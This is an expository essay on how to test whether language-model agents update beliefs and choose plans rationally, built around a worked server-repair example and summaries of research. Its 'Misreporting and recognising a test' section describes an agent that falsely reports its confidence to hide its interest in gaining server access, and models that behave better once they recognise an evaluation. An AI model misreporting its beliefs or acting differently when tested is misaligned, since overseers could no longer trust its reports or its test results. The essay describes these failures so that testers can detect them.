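The diagnostic indicates a database fault with probability 0.1 if the configuration is at fault, and with probability 0.34 overall. After that reading, the probability of a configuration fault therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.1 × 0.7/0.34, or 0.206. Leaving aside the 10 already spent on the diagnostic, repairing the database now has an expected value of 79.4, and repairing the configuration has an expected value of 20.6. Keeping to the configuration repair therefore lowers the expected value by 58.8.

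Coherence doesn't guarantee a good update. An agent that assigns the two faults probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before the reading, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, is coherent both times but has changed its probabilities too little. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call rationality among beliefs held at the same moment synchronic, and rationality over time diachronic.

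The table shows four agents that all started at 0.7 and all received a database reading.

| Belief in a configuration fault after the reading | Repair | Belief fits the evidence | Repair fits the belief | Regret by the agent's own belief | Loss by the belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.206 | Database | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.206 | Configuration | Yes | No | 58.8 | 58.8 |
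| 0.7 | Configuration | No | Yes | 0 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | Database | No | No | 40 | 0 |

A tester who checked only the repair could not distinguish the two agents that repair the configuration, although one ignored the reading and the other ignored its own belief. The agent that stays at 0.7 and repairs the database makes both mistakes, but they cancel out, so the same tester would judge it correct.

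A good revision can leave the plan unchanged. A configuration reading would have raised the agent's belief to about 0.95 and supported the repair it already favoured. An agent can also update poorly and still pick the right repair, as it does if its belief falls from 0.7 to 0.45 after the database reading, only half as far as it should.

Sometimes the right revision is to drop a step. If the agent finds an error message that raises its belief to 0.95 before it runs the diagnostic, no result could change its choice of repair, so it should skip the planned diagnostic. A coding agent may be doing the same when it skips a reproduction test because the bug report makes the fault obvious, although its adherence score will fall.

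### When the evidence turns out to be worthless

Now suppose the agent learns that the diagnostic read an old log, written before the failure, so the reading isn't evidence about this fault. The agent can't run the diagnostic again. Its belief should return to 0.7, which makes repairing the configuration the better choice again, at 70 against 30.

The agent conditionalises on all its evidence, which now includes the log's age, so it needs no special rule for withdrawing evidence. A database reading from an old log is equally likely whichever part has failed today, so the odds between the two faults return to what they were before the agent saw the reading.

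An agent that now repairs the configuration has a regret of 0. If it had made the same repair a minute earlier, before it learned about the log, its regret would have been 58.8. Its actions are the same in both cases, so a tester needs to record what the agent had been told before each action.

This is a useful extra test because the database reading stays in the agent's context window after the correction and might keep influencing the model. If the agent's belief stays near 0.206 and it repairs the database, the repair is consistent with its belief, but the agent has failed to update that belief.

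### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later point in its plan, it still prefers to do what the plan prescribes there. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditionalisation is dynamically consistent at every point it foresaw when planning.

To see why, write $\pi_e$ for the part of a plan that the agent carries out after result $e$. The value of the whole plan is the average value of these parts:

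$$EU(\pi)=\sum_e P(e)\,EU(\pi_e\mid e).$$

If the agent has adopted the best available plan, it won't find a better continuation than the planned one after a result $e^*$. If it found one worth $d$ more, writing that continuation into the original plan would have raised the plan's value by $P(e^*)\times d$, so the original plan couldn't have been the best available.

An agent that plans to "test, then repair the configuration regardless" would want to change course if the test result indicated a database fault. This plan already had a regret of 20 when the agent adopted it. If the agent had planned to repair whichever component the test indicated, it would have no reason to revise its plan after seeing the result.

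The formula also shows that once the agent observes an action's outcome, the outcomes that didn't occur no longer affect expected utility unless the agent could still reach them by another path. Dearden and Boutilier (1994), in *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, use this to save computing time. Their planner searches a few steps ahead, takes the best action, observes what happened, and plans from there, ignoring the outcomes that didn't occur.

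### What breaks dynamic consistency

The argument covers only results that the agent foresaw. Suppose the diagnostic reports an expired security certificate, a fault the agent had never considered. The agent can't use Bayes' rule to update on this report, because it gave the report a probability of zero and the formula would divide by zero. It has to add the new fault to its list and assign new probabilities. A tester can still compute regret from the new probabilities, but can't use the old ones to work out what the new ones should be. The same problem arises with the old log if the agent had never considered that it might find one.

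The agent's preferences may also change. Suppose that after the database reading, the operator explains that repairing the database would delete the day's orders, so a successful repair is worth only 20. Repairing the database is then worth about 15.9, less than the 20.6 for repairing the configuration, and the agent is right to abandon its plan. If the agent had expected an instruction like this, it could have treated it as another observation and planned for it.

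Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, can break dynamic consistency even when nothing unexpected happens. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the preference famous in 1961 with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose an agent draws a ball without looking and wins a prize if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and must bet on red or black for the same prize. The agent judges each option by the lowest chance of winning that the mix allows.

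A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which could have a chance as low as 1/3. The agent compares the lowest possible chances, so it plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. There might be no black balls at all, so the lowest chance for black is now zero, while the lowest for red is 1/3. The agent switches to red, although it foresaw this news and still wants the same prize. A sophisticated chooser would predict the switch and plan around it. An expected-utility maximiser has a single probability for each colour, so it would rank the two bets the same way before and after the news.

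Language model agents can also lose information. If the program running the agent deletes the database reading to shorten the context, the agent may return to its earlier probability of 0.7 and go back to repairing the configuration. The repair would fit that belief, but Bayes' rule would not justify the change in belief, because the agent has learned nothing new.

### Reconsidering too often

An ideal agent could work out its whole plan at the start and reconsider it only if something unforeseen happened. Real agents can't plan for everything, so some reconsideration is worthwhile. But reconsidering takes time, and an agent that keeps reopening its plan may never finish it.

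Suppose reviewing a plan lowers the agent's utility by 5 and has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that raises it by 30. The expected gain is 3, which is less than 5, so the agent should skip the review. Reviewing would be worthwhile only if the chance of finding an improvement were above one in six. Skipping the review is the right decision even in the 10% of cases where the agent misses an improvement.

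How often to review depends on how quickly things change. If each step brings a 2% chance of a change that makes a review worth 30, reviewing after every step costs 5 to gain 0.6 on average. Ten steps have to pass before a review pays for itself. If the chance is 20% per step, reviewing after every step gains 6 and is worth the cost. (These figures leave out what the agent loses by following an outdated plan in the meantime.)

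The agent can't decide when to review its plan by calculating the value of each review, because that calculation also takes time. Bratman argues that intentions should be stable. An agent relies on habits about when to reconsider, and those habits are rational if they serve it well over many cases. Bratman, Israel and Pollack's 1988 agent design has a filter that screens out new options that conflict with existing plans, and an override that lets through the ones that look important enough to justify reconsidering. A repair agent might have an override for any diagnostic reading that indicates a different fault from the one it plans to repair.

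Rao and Georgeff describe the problem as balancing commitment against reconsideration. In their 1991 logic of intention they define three strengths of commitment:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it comes to believe that achieving it is no longer possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the goal behind it.

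If it discovered that it had no permission to edit the configuration, a blindly committed repair agent would keep trying, while a single-minded one would stop. But none of these rules deals with the database reading. After the reading, the configuration repair still has a 20.6% chance of success and the agent still wants a working service, so a single-minded agent could keep its intention, at an expected loss of 58.8. The rules don't take probabilities into account, so they give an agent no reason to drop a plan that is still possible but no longer worth trying. They do less harm if the agent commits to restoring the service and leaves the choice of repair open.

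David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the effects of commitment in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their simulated agents moved around a grid on which holes appeared and disappeared, and scored points by reaching a hole before it disappeared. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time replanning. Cautious agents tended to do better when the grid changed quickly. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered when they noticed that their target had disappeared, which is the kind of trigger that Bratman's override provides.

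Dearden and Boutilier's planner controls its computation time in similar ways. If an agent has 6 actions with 3 possible outcomes each, looking one step ahead means examining 18 outcomes, two steps 324, and three steps 5,832. The planner stores the best action for each situation it has already analysed and reuses it instead of searching again. It also stops examining an action that couldn't become the top choice even if its remaining outcomes had the best possible results. By the same reasoning, the repair agent needn't reread the log if nothing in it could change the repair.

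### Do language models update as the evidence warrants?

A tester can compare a model's new belief with the one that follows from its own probabilities. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* for several ways of having a model take in evidence. They elicited the model's starting probabilities for four fixed hypotheses and its probability for the evidence under each one, as Filbry, Melo and Gal explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). Multiplying these gives the Bayesian answer. Chen and colleagues use the term "information processing gap" for the distance between that answer and the model's final belief.

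Some of the methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that those probabilities must be wrong.

The repair example shows how that could happen. Suppose the agent says the diagnostic is 90% reliable, but its true reliability is 60%. After a database reading, Bayes' rule applied to the agent's figures gives a configuration fault a probability of 0.206. The true reliability gives 0.61. An agent that lowers its probability only to 0.6 has not followed Bayes' rule on its own figures, but its new belief is about right, and repairing the configuration is the right choice. A tester who put 0.206 into the regret formula would get a regret of 58.8 for the agent. The plan is better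 judged by the belief the agent actually reached, with the gap between 0.6 and 0.206 reported separately as an updating error.

Filbry and colleagues tested belief updating over longer sequences. In one task, the model played 20 Questions with 40 animals as possible targets. The model chose the questions, and the researchers checked its beliefs against its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. In the other task, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gave it eight candidates, their starting probabilities, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result.

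When five open models answered without reasoning first, none updated its beliefs accurately on either task. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Reasoning helped the three models that could use it. Their answers almost matched Bayes' rule on the simple version of ProteinWorld, where Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In 20 Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

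On a harder version of ProteinWorld that requires a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed one but sometimes made up the output. When Filbry and colleagues let the model run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

A repair agent's situation is more like 20 Questions than ProteinWorld, because the agent isn't given exact probabilities and must estimate how reliable the diagnostic is. Its evidence also arrives over a long run, mixed with other text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing games updated in a roughly Bayesian way in early rounds but got worse as the interaction went on. In the early rounds, beliefs decoded from the models' activations followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated.

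Other experiments suggest that model size and the kind of evidence both affect how well models update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models update more consistently. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also found improvement with size among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, though these matched the Bayesian answer only occasionally. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues) found that models handle coin tosses in a broadly Bayesian way and that their errors come mostly from poor priors.

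Evidence from another player's behaviour seems harder to use. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. The beliefs were closer to those of a reasoner who ignored the opponent's bets than to those of one who considered them. The difference was small but statistically clear (0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1). The model dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

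### Changes of belief that are predictable in advance

An agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its belief will move. If it expects to become more confident, it should already be more confident. In the earlier repair example, the agent's possible beliefs after the diagnostic average out to the 0.7 it started with. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Testers can check it without knowing the truth or how reliable the evidence is.

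He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured violations by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{before}}+\text{error}.$$

The slope $M$ should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. Using three system prompts, they tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. They used GPT-4o to rate how strongly each step of the models' reasoning expressed a belief.

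The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

These slopes apply at each step, so their effects compound. With a slope of 0.04 and drift away from 0.5, an agent whose belief started at 0.7 would exceed 0.8 after eleven steps of reasoning without any new evidence. Given that belief, it would be right to skip the diagnostic. The agent would therefore pass a test of plan rationality, and only a test of updating could detect the error.

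Some of the apparent entrenchment could come from how models write. Suppose a model believes 0.8 throughout but writes cautiously at first and more firmly at the end, so that GPT-4o reads its belief as 0.7 and then 0.8. If a constant belief of 0.2 is likewise read as 0.3 and then 0.2, the slope of the change in reading against the first reading is 0.5, although the model never changed its mind. Random errors in the readings can't explain the result, because they push the slope the other way. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect Bayesian would show a slope of about −0.1.

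He and colleagues studied how beliefs change while a model reasons, and left its response to outside evidence for future work. The pattern may reverse when outside evidence arrives. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, models proposed batches of experiments and saw the results before proposing more. The researchers calculated the same slope and a second statistic comparing how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. For instance, when the repair agent reads the diagnostic, the average squared change in its belief is 0.126, and the variance $p(1-p)$ also falls by 0.126 on average, from 0.210 to 0.084.

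The results ruled out entrenchment. The models appeared to discard most of their prior belief after the first batch, and later updates were closer to Bayesian updating. An agent might therefore hold an opinion too firmly while reasoning without new data, then abandon it too easily when data arrive. Noise is a problem here too, because random errors in measuring beliefs would also produce a negative slope.

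A model's beliefs can also drift as it answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models answered a multiple-choice question several times in a row, and their exact answer probabilities shifted early in the series, although the only new text was their own earlier answers. This is a reason for a repair agent to ask for each probability in a fresh copy of the context, without its earlier answers.

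### Evidence that agents see and don't use

In longer tasks, agents often persist in a mistake even when their context window contains evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces where errors entered about 94 faulty runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the contradicting evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued unchanged. For example, a verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

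In the 41 silent runs, the agents seem to have failed to update their beliefs, while in the 19 acknowledged ones they more likely failed to replan. Neither reading is certain, because nobody asked the agents for a probability, and an agent may take in a fact without mentioning it or repeat a warning without changing its beliefs. All of these runs contained a fault, so we can't use the counts to estimate how often agents handle contradictory evidence well.

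Agents or their tools responded to a deviation in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying. No response fully removed the error, though four partly removed it. Typically, the agent chose a different next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so it repeated the same loop in another form. For the repair agent, this would mean restarting the service in three different ways because it still believed the database was fine. Each new plan might be reasonable given that belief, so asking the agent to replan again wouldn't help.

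*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a clearer case of agents failing to take up evidence. The researchers planted task solutions where agents would come across them, then looked at attempts in which an agent found the solution but didn't use it. On a set of software bugs, both models tested failed to mention the solution in over 96% of these attempts. A language model classified the attempts, and the researchers checked the quotations it cited in 50 cases and found them all correct. Few agents had rejected the solution as a trap. A model that never mentions a complete answer in its own terminal output probably hasn't changed its belief about how to fix the bug.

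### When a tool fails

A failed tool call is also evidence. Suppose the diagnostic times out. The agent pays the diagnostic's cost of 10 only if it gets a reading, and each retry costs 2. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that the failure is temporary, and that a retry works half the time if it is. A retry therefore has a 25% chance of working. A working diagnostic makes the agent 10 better off than an immediate repair, so the expected gain from a retry is 2.5. Retrying is worthwhile because this is more than the cost of 2.

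If the retry also fails, the probability that the failure is temporary drops to one third. Another retry would have a one in six chance of working and an expected gain of about 1.7, so its net expected value is negative. The agent should stop retrying and repair the configuration. If it still thinks a temporary failure is as likely as not after five failed attempts, it has failed to update its beliefs. An agent can also fail to replan, for example by continuing to call a tool it is sure is permanently broken.

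Software often makes this decision for the agent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for reflection. In the example above, neither the second nor the third retry would be worth making. If retries used fewer resources or the agent thought success more likely, three could be too few.

Several benchmarks now cause tool failures on purpose. ToolMaze, for example, combines obvious and hidden failures with temporary and permanent ones. Hidden failures test belief updating more, because the agent has to notice that a result is wrong before it can reconsider anything. One version of the prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) warns agents that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and asks them to stop and report if no approach works. If an agent recovers well only with such a warning, it probably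 knew how to replan but underestimated the chance that a result was faulty.

Success rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) judges replanning by how closely the new plan matches a human-written one and by whether the agent completes the task. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the replanning prompt includes the history of the run and an instruction to continue from the failed step. A tester could also ask the model about its belief at that point, in a separate copy of the context, to see whether the belief had changed before the plan did.

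### Finding out which step failed

Suppose the repair agent gets a database reading and still repairs the configuration. The tester can copy its context window from just after the reading and ask one copy for the probability of a configuration fault. If the answer is about 0.2, the agent updated its belief well but then made a poor choice. If it is still about 0.7, the choice fits the agent's belief, and the tester should examine how the agent updated that belief after the reading.

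A second copy of the agent can estimate the diagnostic's reliability. If the estimate is 90%, the agent's belief should have fallen to 0.206. If it is 55%, the belief should have fallen only to about 0.66, and repairing the configuration is the right choice given the agent's own estimates. In that case, the operator could correct the agent by telling it the diagnostic's actual reliability.

The tester can also tell a third copy that the probability of a configuration fault is now 0.206 and see which repair it makes. If it switches to repairing the database, the original agent would probably have done so too, had it updated correctly. If it still repairs the configuration, better updating alone wouldn't have corrected the original agent's plan. An agent can fail in both ways at once, so a tester should run this check even when the first copy answers 0.7.

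## What behavioural tests of rationality cannot establish

Suppose a repair agent states coherent probabilities, plans to run a diagnostic and choose a repair based on the result, updates its belief correctly and then makes that repair. It passes every test of plan rationality. But concluding that the agent is rational requires assumptions about its goals, whether it reports its beliefs honestly and how much computation it can do. Critics question each of these assumptions, and some doubt that standards of rationality apply to language models at all.

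### Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function

A test that looks only at behaviour faces this objection:

1. Behaviour is rational if it maximises expected utility for some utility function.
2. A utility function may depend on the whole history of what the agent saw and did.
3. For any behaviour, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to the histories it produces and 0 to all others.
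4. Therefore all behaviour is rational.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, likewise note that any policy is optimal for some objective. Calling a policy optimal therefore means little unless we specify the objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing more of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine what it wants. They imagine an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function will fit the behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed actions.

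For example, suppose the repair agent gets a database reading, lowers its probability of a configuration fault to 0.206, and repairs the configuration anyway. All the explanations in the table fit this action. The table gives the agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A working service | Picks the repair with the lower expected utility | 58.8 |
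| A service that stays down | Maximises expected utility | 0 |
| To repair the configuration, whatever is broken | Maximises expected utility | 0 |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | 0 |
| To avoid repairing the configuration | Picks the option it likes least | 100 |

We cannot identify the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to generate the agent's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three kinds of explanation in the table add almost nothing to such a description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the wants and the planner, which turns the first explanation into the second, hardly changes the length.

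A sensible account of a person's wants and biases is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible account is longer as a conjecture. The length of an account written as a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest.

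The best reply is to restrict the utility function before looking at the behaviour. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share assumptions about what others are likely to want. A tester can write such assumptions down. For example, if the repair agent's utility can depend only on whether the service works and how long the repair takes, the agent can't value repairing configurations for its own sake. Running the diagnostic and then repairing the configuration regardless of the result is therefore irrational, whatever the agent believes.

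*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) depends on such a restriction for its predictions. It describes people who adopt new preferences to justify past mistakes. For example, Bob pays $100 for a basketball ticket, then drives 60 miles through a snowstorm to use it, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. He can justify this by deciding that he loves basketball. Suppose he instead pays $100 for a financial option that would lose him another $20 if he used it in a snowstorm. No plausible preference justifies using it, so the theory predicts that he won't. If the theory also let Bob become indifferent to everything, he could excuse any mistake without changing what he does, and the theory would predict nothing new.

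The restriction can be fairly weak. Andrews describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that assumes only that the agent wants money and is either averse or neutral to risk. Suppose we sell the repair agent some tickets that pay out if the configuration is at fault and others that pay out if the database is. When configuration tickets cost 60 cents and database tickets 40 cents, the agent buys more configuration tickets than database tickets. When both cost 50 cents, it buys more database tickets. To make the first purchase, the agent must believe the probability of a configuration fault is at least 0.6. To make the second, it must believe the probability is at most 0.5. If the agent has learned nothing in between, no single belief fits both purchases. The tester can find this out without knowing the agent's belief or its exact utility.

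Stating the payoffs is a stronger restriction, but the agent may not adopt them. If it then does badly by those payoffs, it may have planned poorly or it may have different goals.

### Charitable interpretation and circularity

Interpretationist philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, have held that an agent has only the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. On many versions of this view, an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it makes the agent more reasonable. If a tester assigns beliefs in this way and then finds that the agent's plan fits them, the fit may result from the method and reveal little about the agent.

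A theorist could explain away the muddled agent's rollback this way. But the circularity isn't complete if the payoffs are fixed. In the repair example, the interpreter can find beliefs that justify four of the six plans. Even acting against the diagnostic's result makes sense if the agent thinks the diagnostic is usually wrong. But no belief justifies the two plans that ignore the result.

To remove more of the circularity, a tester can measure beliefs without looking at the choices they are supposed to explain. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's strength of belief in a statement using only its answers to a question. They add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree that the statement is true, then divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing:

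$$\text{credence}=\frac{\Pr(\text{agree})}{\Pr(\text{agree})+\Pr(\text{disagree})}.$$

If the model has a 56% chance of agreeing that the configuration is at fault, a 24% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of saying something else, its credence is 0.7. The agent might still repair the configuration at once, so comparing its plan with its belief is a real test.

Requiring the interpreter to predict new choices also limits which beliefs it can attribute to the agent. Suppose the interpreter explains an immediate repair by saying that the agent gives a probability of 0.85 to the configuration being at fault. We then offer a copy of the agent a ticket worth 100 if the database is at fault. With that belief and utility linear in the payoff, the copy should pay at most 15. If it pays 25, it must give the database a probability of at least 0.25, and therefore the configuration at most 0.75,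 which is too low to justify skipping the diagnostic. Smolin and Wilder's experiments similarly inferred a belief from one set of answers and used it to predict another.

We still need charity to treat a number the model writes as a probability, as an interpretationist could reply. But we can make this assumption once for all the answers and test whether it predicts well, so we can't adjust it for each plan to make that plan look rational.

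### Misreporting and recognising a test

Even independent reports may be dishonest. Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies that if an honest agent and a dishonest one would produce the same reports and choices, we can't tell from the data which one we have. The tests Andrews describes have the same limit, although they check everything a standard of rationality implies about the data collected.

Suppose the repair agent is 95% sure that the configuration is at fault, but running the diagnostic would also give it access to a server, which it values at 30. Running the diagnostic is worth 110 to the agent, including the access, and repairing at once is worth 95. If the agent reported its belief honestly, a tester who didn't know it valued the access would compute a regret of 15 for running the diagnostic and might ask questions. The agent reports 70% instead, and the measured regret is zero.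 The plan is rational by the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but the tester is wrong about both and so is likely to mispredict what the agent does next.

Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula for credence given above covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and that it fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes.

A tester can make this kind of deception harder by changing the payoffs. If the diagnostic costs 22, an agent that really believes 0.7 and wants only a working service should skip it. The dishonest agent still prefers to run it, because with the access included, running it is worth 98 and skipping it is worth 95. It must either run the diagnostic and reveal that something is wrong, or skip it and lose 3. Over enough such variations, an agent that lies consistently loses a lot, but it might accept the loss if it cares a lot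 about passing.

An agent may also act differently when it recognises a test. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported that some advanced models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably a test. In some of these evaluations, models behaved better when they had recognised the test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks isn't good evidence that the model took the scenario as real.

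A high pass rate can be misleading if the agent can recognise when it is being tested. An agent might plan carefully whenever it recognises a test and carelessly at all other times. If it recognises 95 tests out of 100, it will fail only five, even though it will plan carelessly every time in ordinary use.

The best reply is to make the test resemble ordinary use, for example by copying a real repair run and changing only the diagnostic's result. The tester can also compare the agent's choices in tests with its choices in past runs where the payoffs were clear. If they match, recognising the test probably doesn't affect the agent's choices much. This comparison works better for common situations than for rare, high-stakes ones, which may have no past runs to compare with.

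### Limited computation

Regret measures how much worse a plan is than the best one available, but the agent may not have enough time or computing power to find the best plan. If we accept that an agent isn't irrational for failing to do something it can't do, positive regret doesn't show that the agent is irrational.

Ortega and colleagues explain that the best policy can be found efficiently when an agent knows how its environment works and can see its current state. Nobody has an efficient way to find the exact best policy when the agent can see only part of the state or has to learn how the environment responds. Agents that repair software usually face at least one of these problems.

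Theorists of bounded rationality have proposed several more realistic standards.

- Epsilon-optimality accepts any plan with a regret below a fixed limit. Repairing the configuration at once, with a regret of 10, passes if the limit is 15 and fails if it is 5.
- Metalevel rationality subtracts the cost of thinking from the value of a plan. The immediate repair passes if working out that the diagnostic is worthwhile would cost more than 10. Resource-rational accounts of human psychology make a similar trade-off.
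- Bounded optimality asks for the best program that could run within the agent's limits, and judges the agent by whether it runs that program.
- The heuristics approach, associated with Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, gives up general standards of optimality in favour of collections of simple rules.

Ortega and colleagues develop a version in which the agent doesn't look at every plan. It picks plans at random, perhaps favouring those that have worked before, and accepts each one with a probability that rises with its utility. If $U^*$ is the highest utility it could hope for, it accepts a plan $\pi$ with probability

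$$e^{\alpha(U(\pi)-U^*)}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent more demanding.

Suppose the repair agent searches its six plans in this way. Each plan is equally likely to come up, rejected plans can come up again, and utilities are rescaled so that the best plan is worth 0.8. With $\alpha=10$, the agent looks at about four plans on average, chooses the best one 66% of the time and has an average regret of 4.6 on the original scale. With $\alpha=2$, it looks at fewer than two plans on average, chooses the best one 30% of the time and has an average regret of 22. The careful search ($\alpha=10$) is better if looking at a plan lowers utility by less than about 8 on the original scale. Above that, the careless search ($\alpha=2$) is better, even though it usually ends in a worse plan.

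Ortega and colleagues ran a search like this over a million policies. Improvements shrank as the search went on, and the effort needed didn't depend on the number of policies, provided that good ones were equally common. This makes the approach more useful for large problems, where checking every policy is impossible.

These standards can excuse any plan. A tester who learns that the agent skipped the diagnostic can always suppose that thinking about it would have cost more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann note that theories of limited computation could in principle redefine many human biases as the best use of a mind's resources in some set of environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice.

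To avoid this, the tester should fix the agent's limits in advance and measure what it can do within them. For example, the tester could give the agent 1,000 tokens of reasoning and ask it to solve a problem with the same structure but different wording. If the agent finds the best plan for that problem, a lack of computation doesn't explain its poor plan in the repair task. If it needs 10,000 tokens to find the best plan, the operator can decide whether the improvement is worth the extra computation.

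This reply doesn't work as well when the hard part is thinking of an option. An agent may compare six listed plans easily but never think of running the diagnostic. It then seems fairer to report regret separately against the plans the agent considered and against the longer list.

### Do the norms of rationality apply?

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it falls short of them. A toaster, for example, is arational, so its inability to hold contradictory beliefs doesn't make it rational. If language models are also arational, finding that a model's probabilities are incoherent doesn't show that it is irrational.

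The argument depends on what a belief is supposed to do. If you believe you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective, but nothing has gone wrong if you only imagine it. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for beliefs, but it may not be for other mental states that represent the world.

A pre-trained model is trained only to predict text, and its internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token. An inaccurate picture of the world would be good enough if it led to accurate predictions, so these states aren't beliefs even if they represent the world. Its training text also contains many contradictions. A model that captured them faithfully would be doing what it was trained to do, so it seems wrong to require it to be coherent.

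Hofweber and colleagues think that a model can come under norms of coherence if it acquires truth as an aim. This could happen in three ways:

- further training that rewards truthful answers
- a connection to the world through something like perception, such as a camera
- training on text that people selected because it was true.

If a model aims at truth, there is an argument that its probabilities should be coherent. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. The agent described earlier gives a probability of 0.85 that the configuration is at fault and 0.30 that the database is. Its total Brier penalty is 0.1125 if the configuration is at fault and 1.2125 if the database is. With probabilities of 0.775 and 0.225, the totals would be 0.1013 and 1.2013. The agent could therefore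 improve its accuracy in either case without learning anything more about the failure.

One objection is that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may teach a model to say what people find convincing, whether or not it is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this worry and leave open exactly what it takes to have truth as a standard. A similar doubt applies to perception, which shows us how things appear.

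*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that following a norm takes experience, intentionality and accountability, and that people use language models in practices governed by norms but the models don't take part in them. On this view, a model can't really lie, and any apparent understanding comes from the people who wrote its training text. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that an agent can respond to reasons without being especially intelligent or always choosing well, and that current models arguably do so to some extent. A model might also reason well but never start an action by itself, a combination that doesn't occur in animals.

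We can test a repair agent without settling this dispute. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish their notion of rationality from a thinner one, on which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. An operator wants the agent's repairs to fit the agent's probabilities, much as a car's owner wants the wheels to turn with the steering wheel. Regret measures failures of this kind whether or not the agent is under any obligation to avoid them.

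The dispute matters more for explaining an inconsistency. A model might contradict itself because it reasons badly, or because it has faithfully learned contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to know how incoherent the training text was. In related experiments, Hofweber and colleagues controlled for this by training a new model on partly artificial text. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

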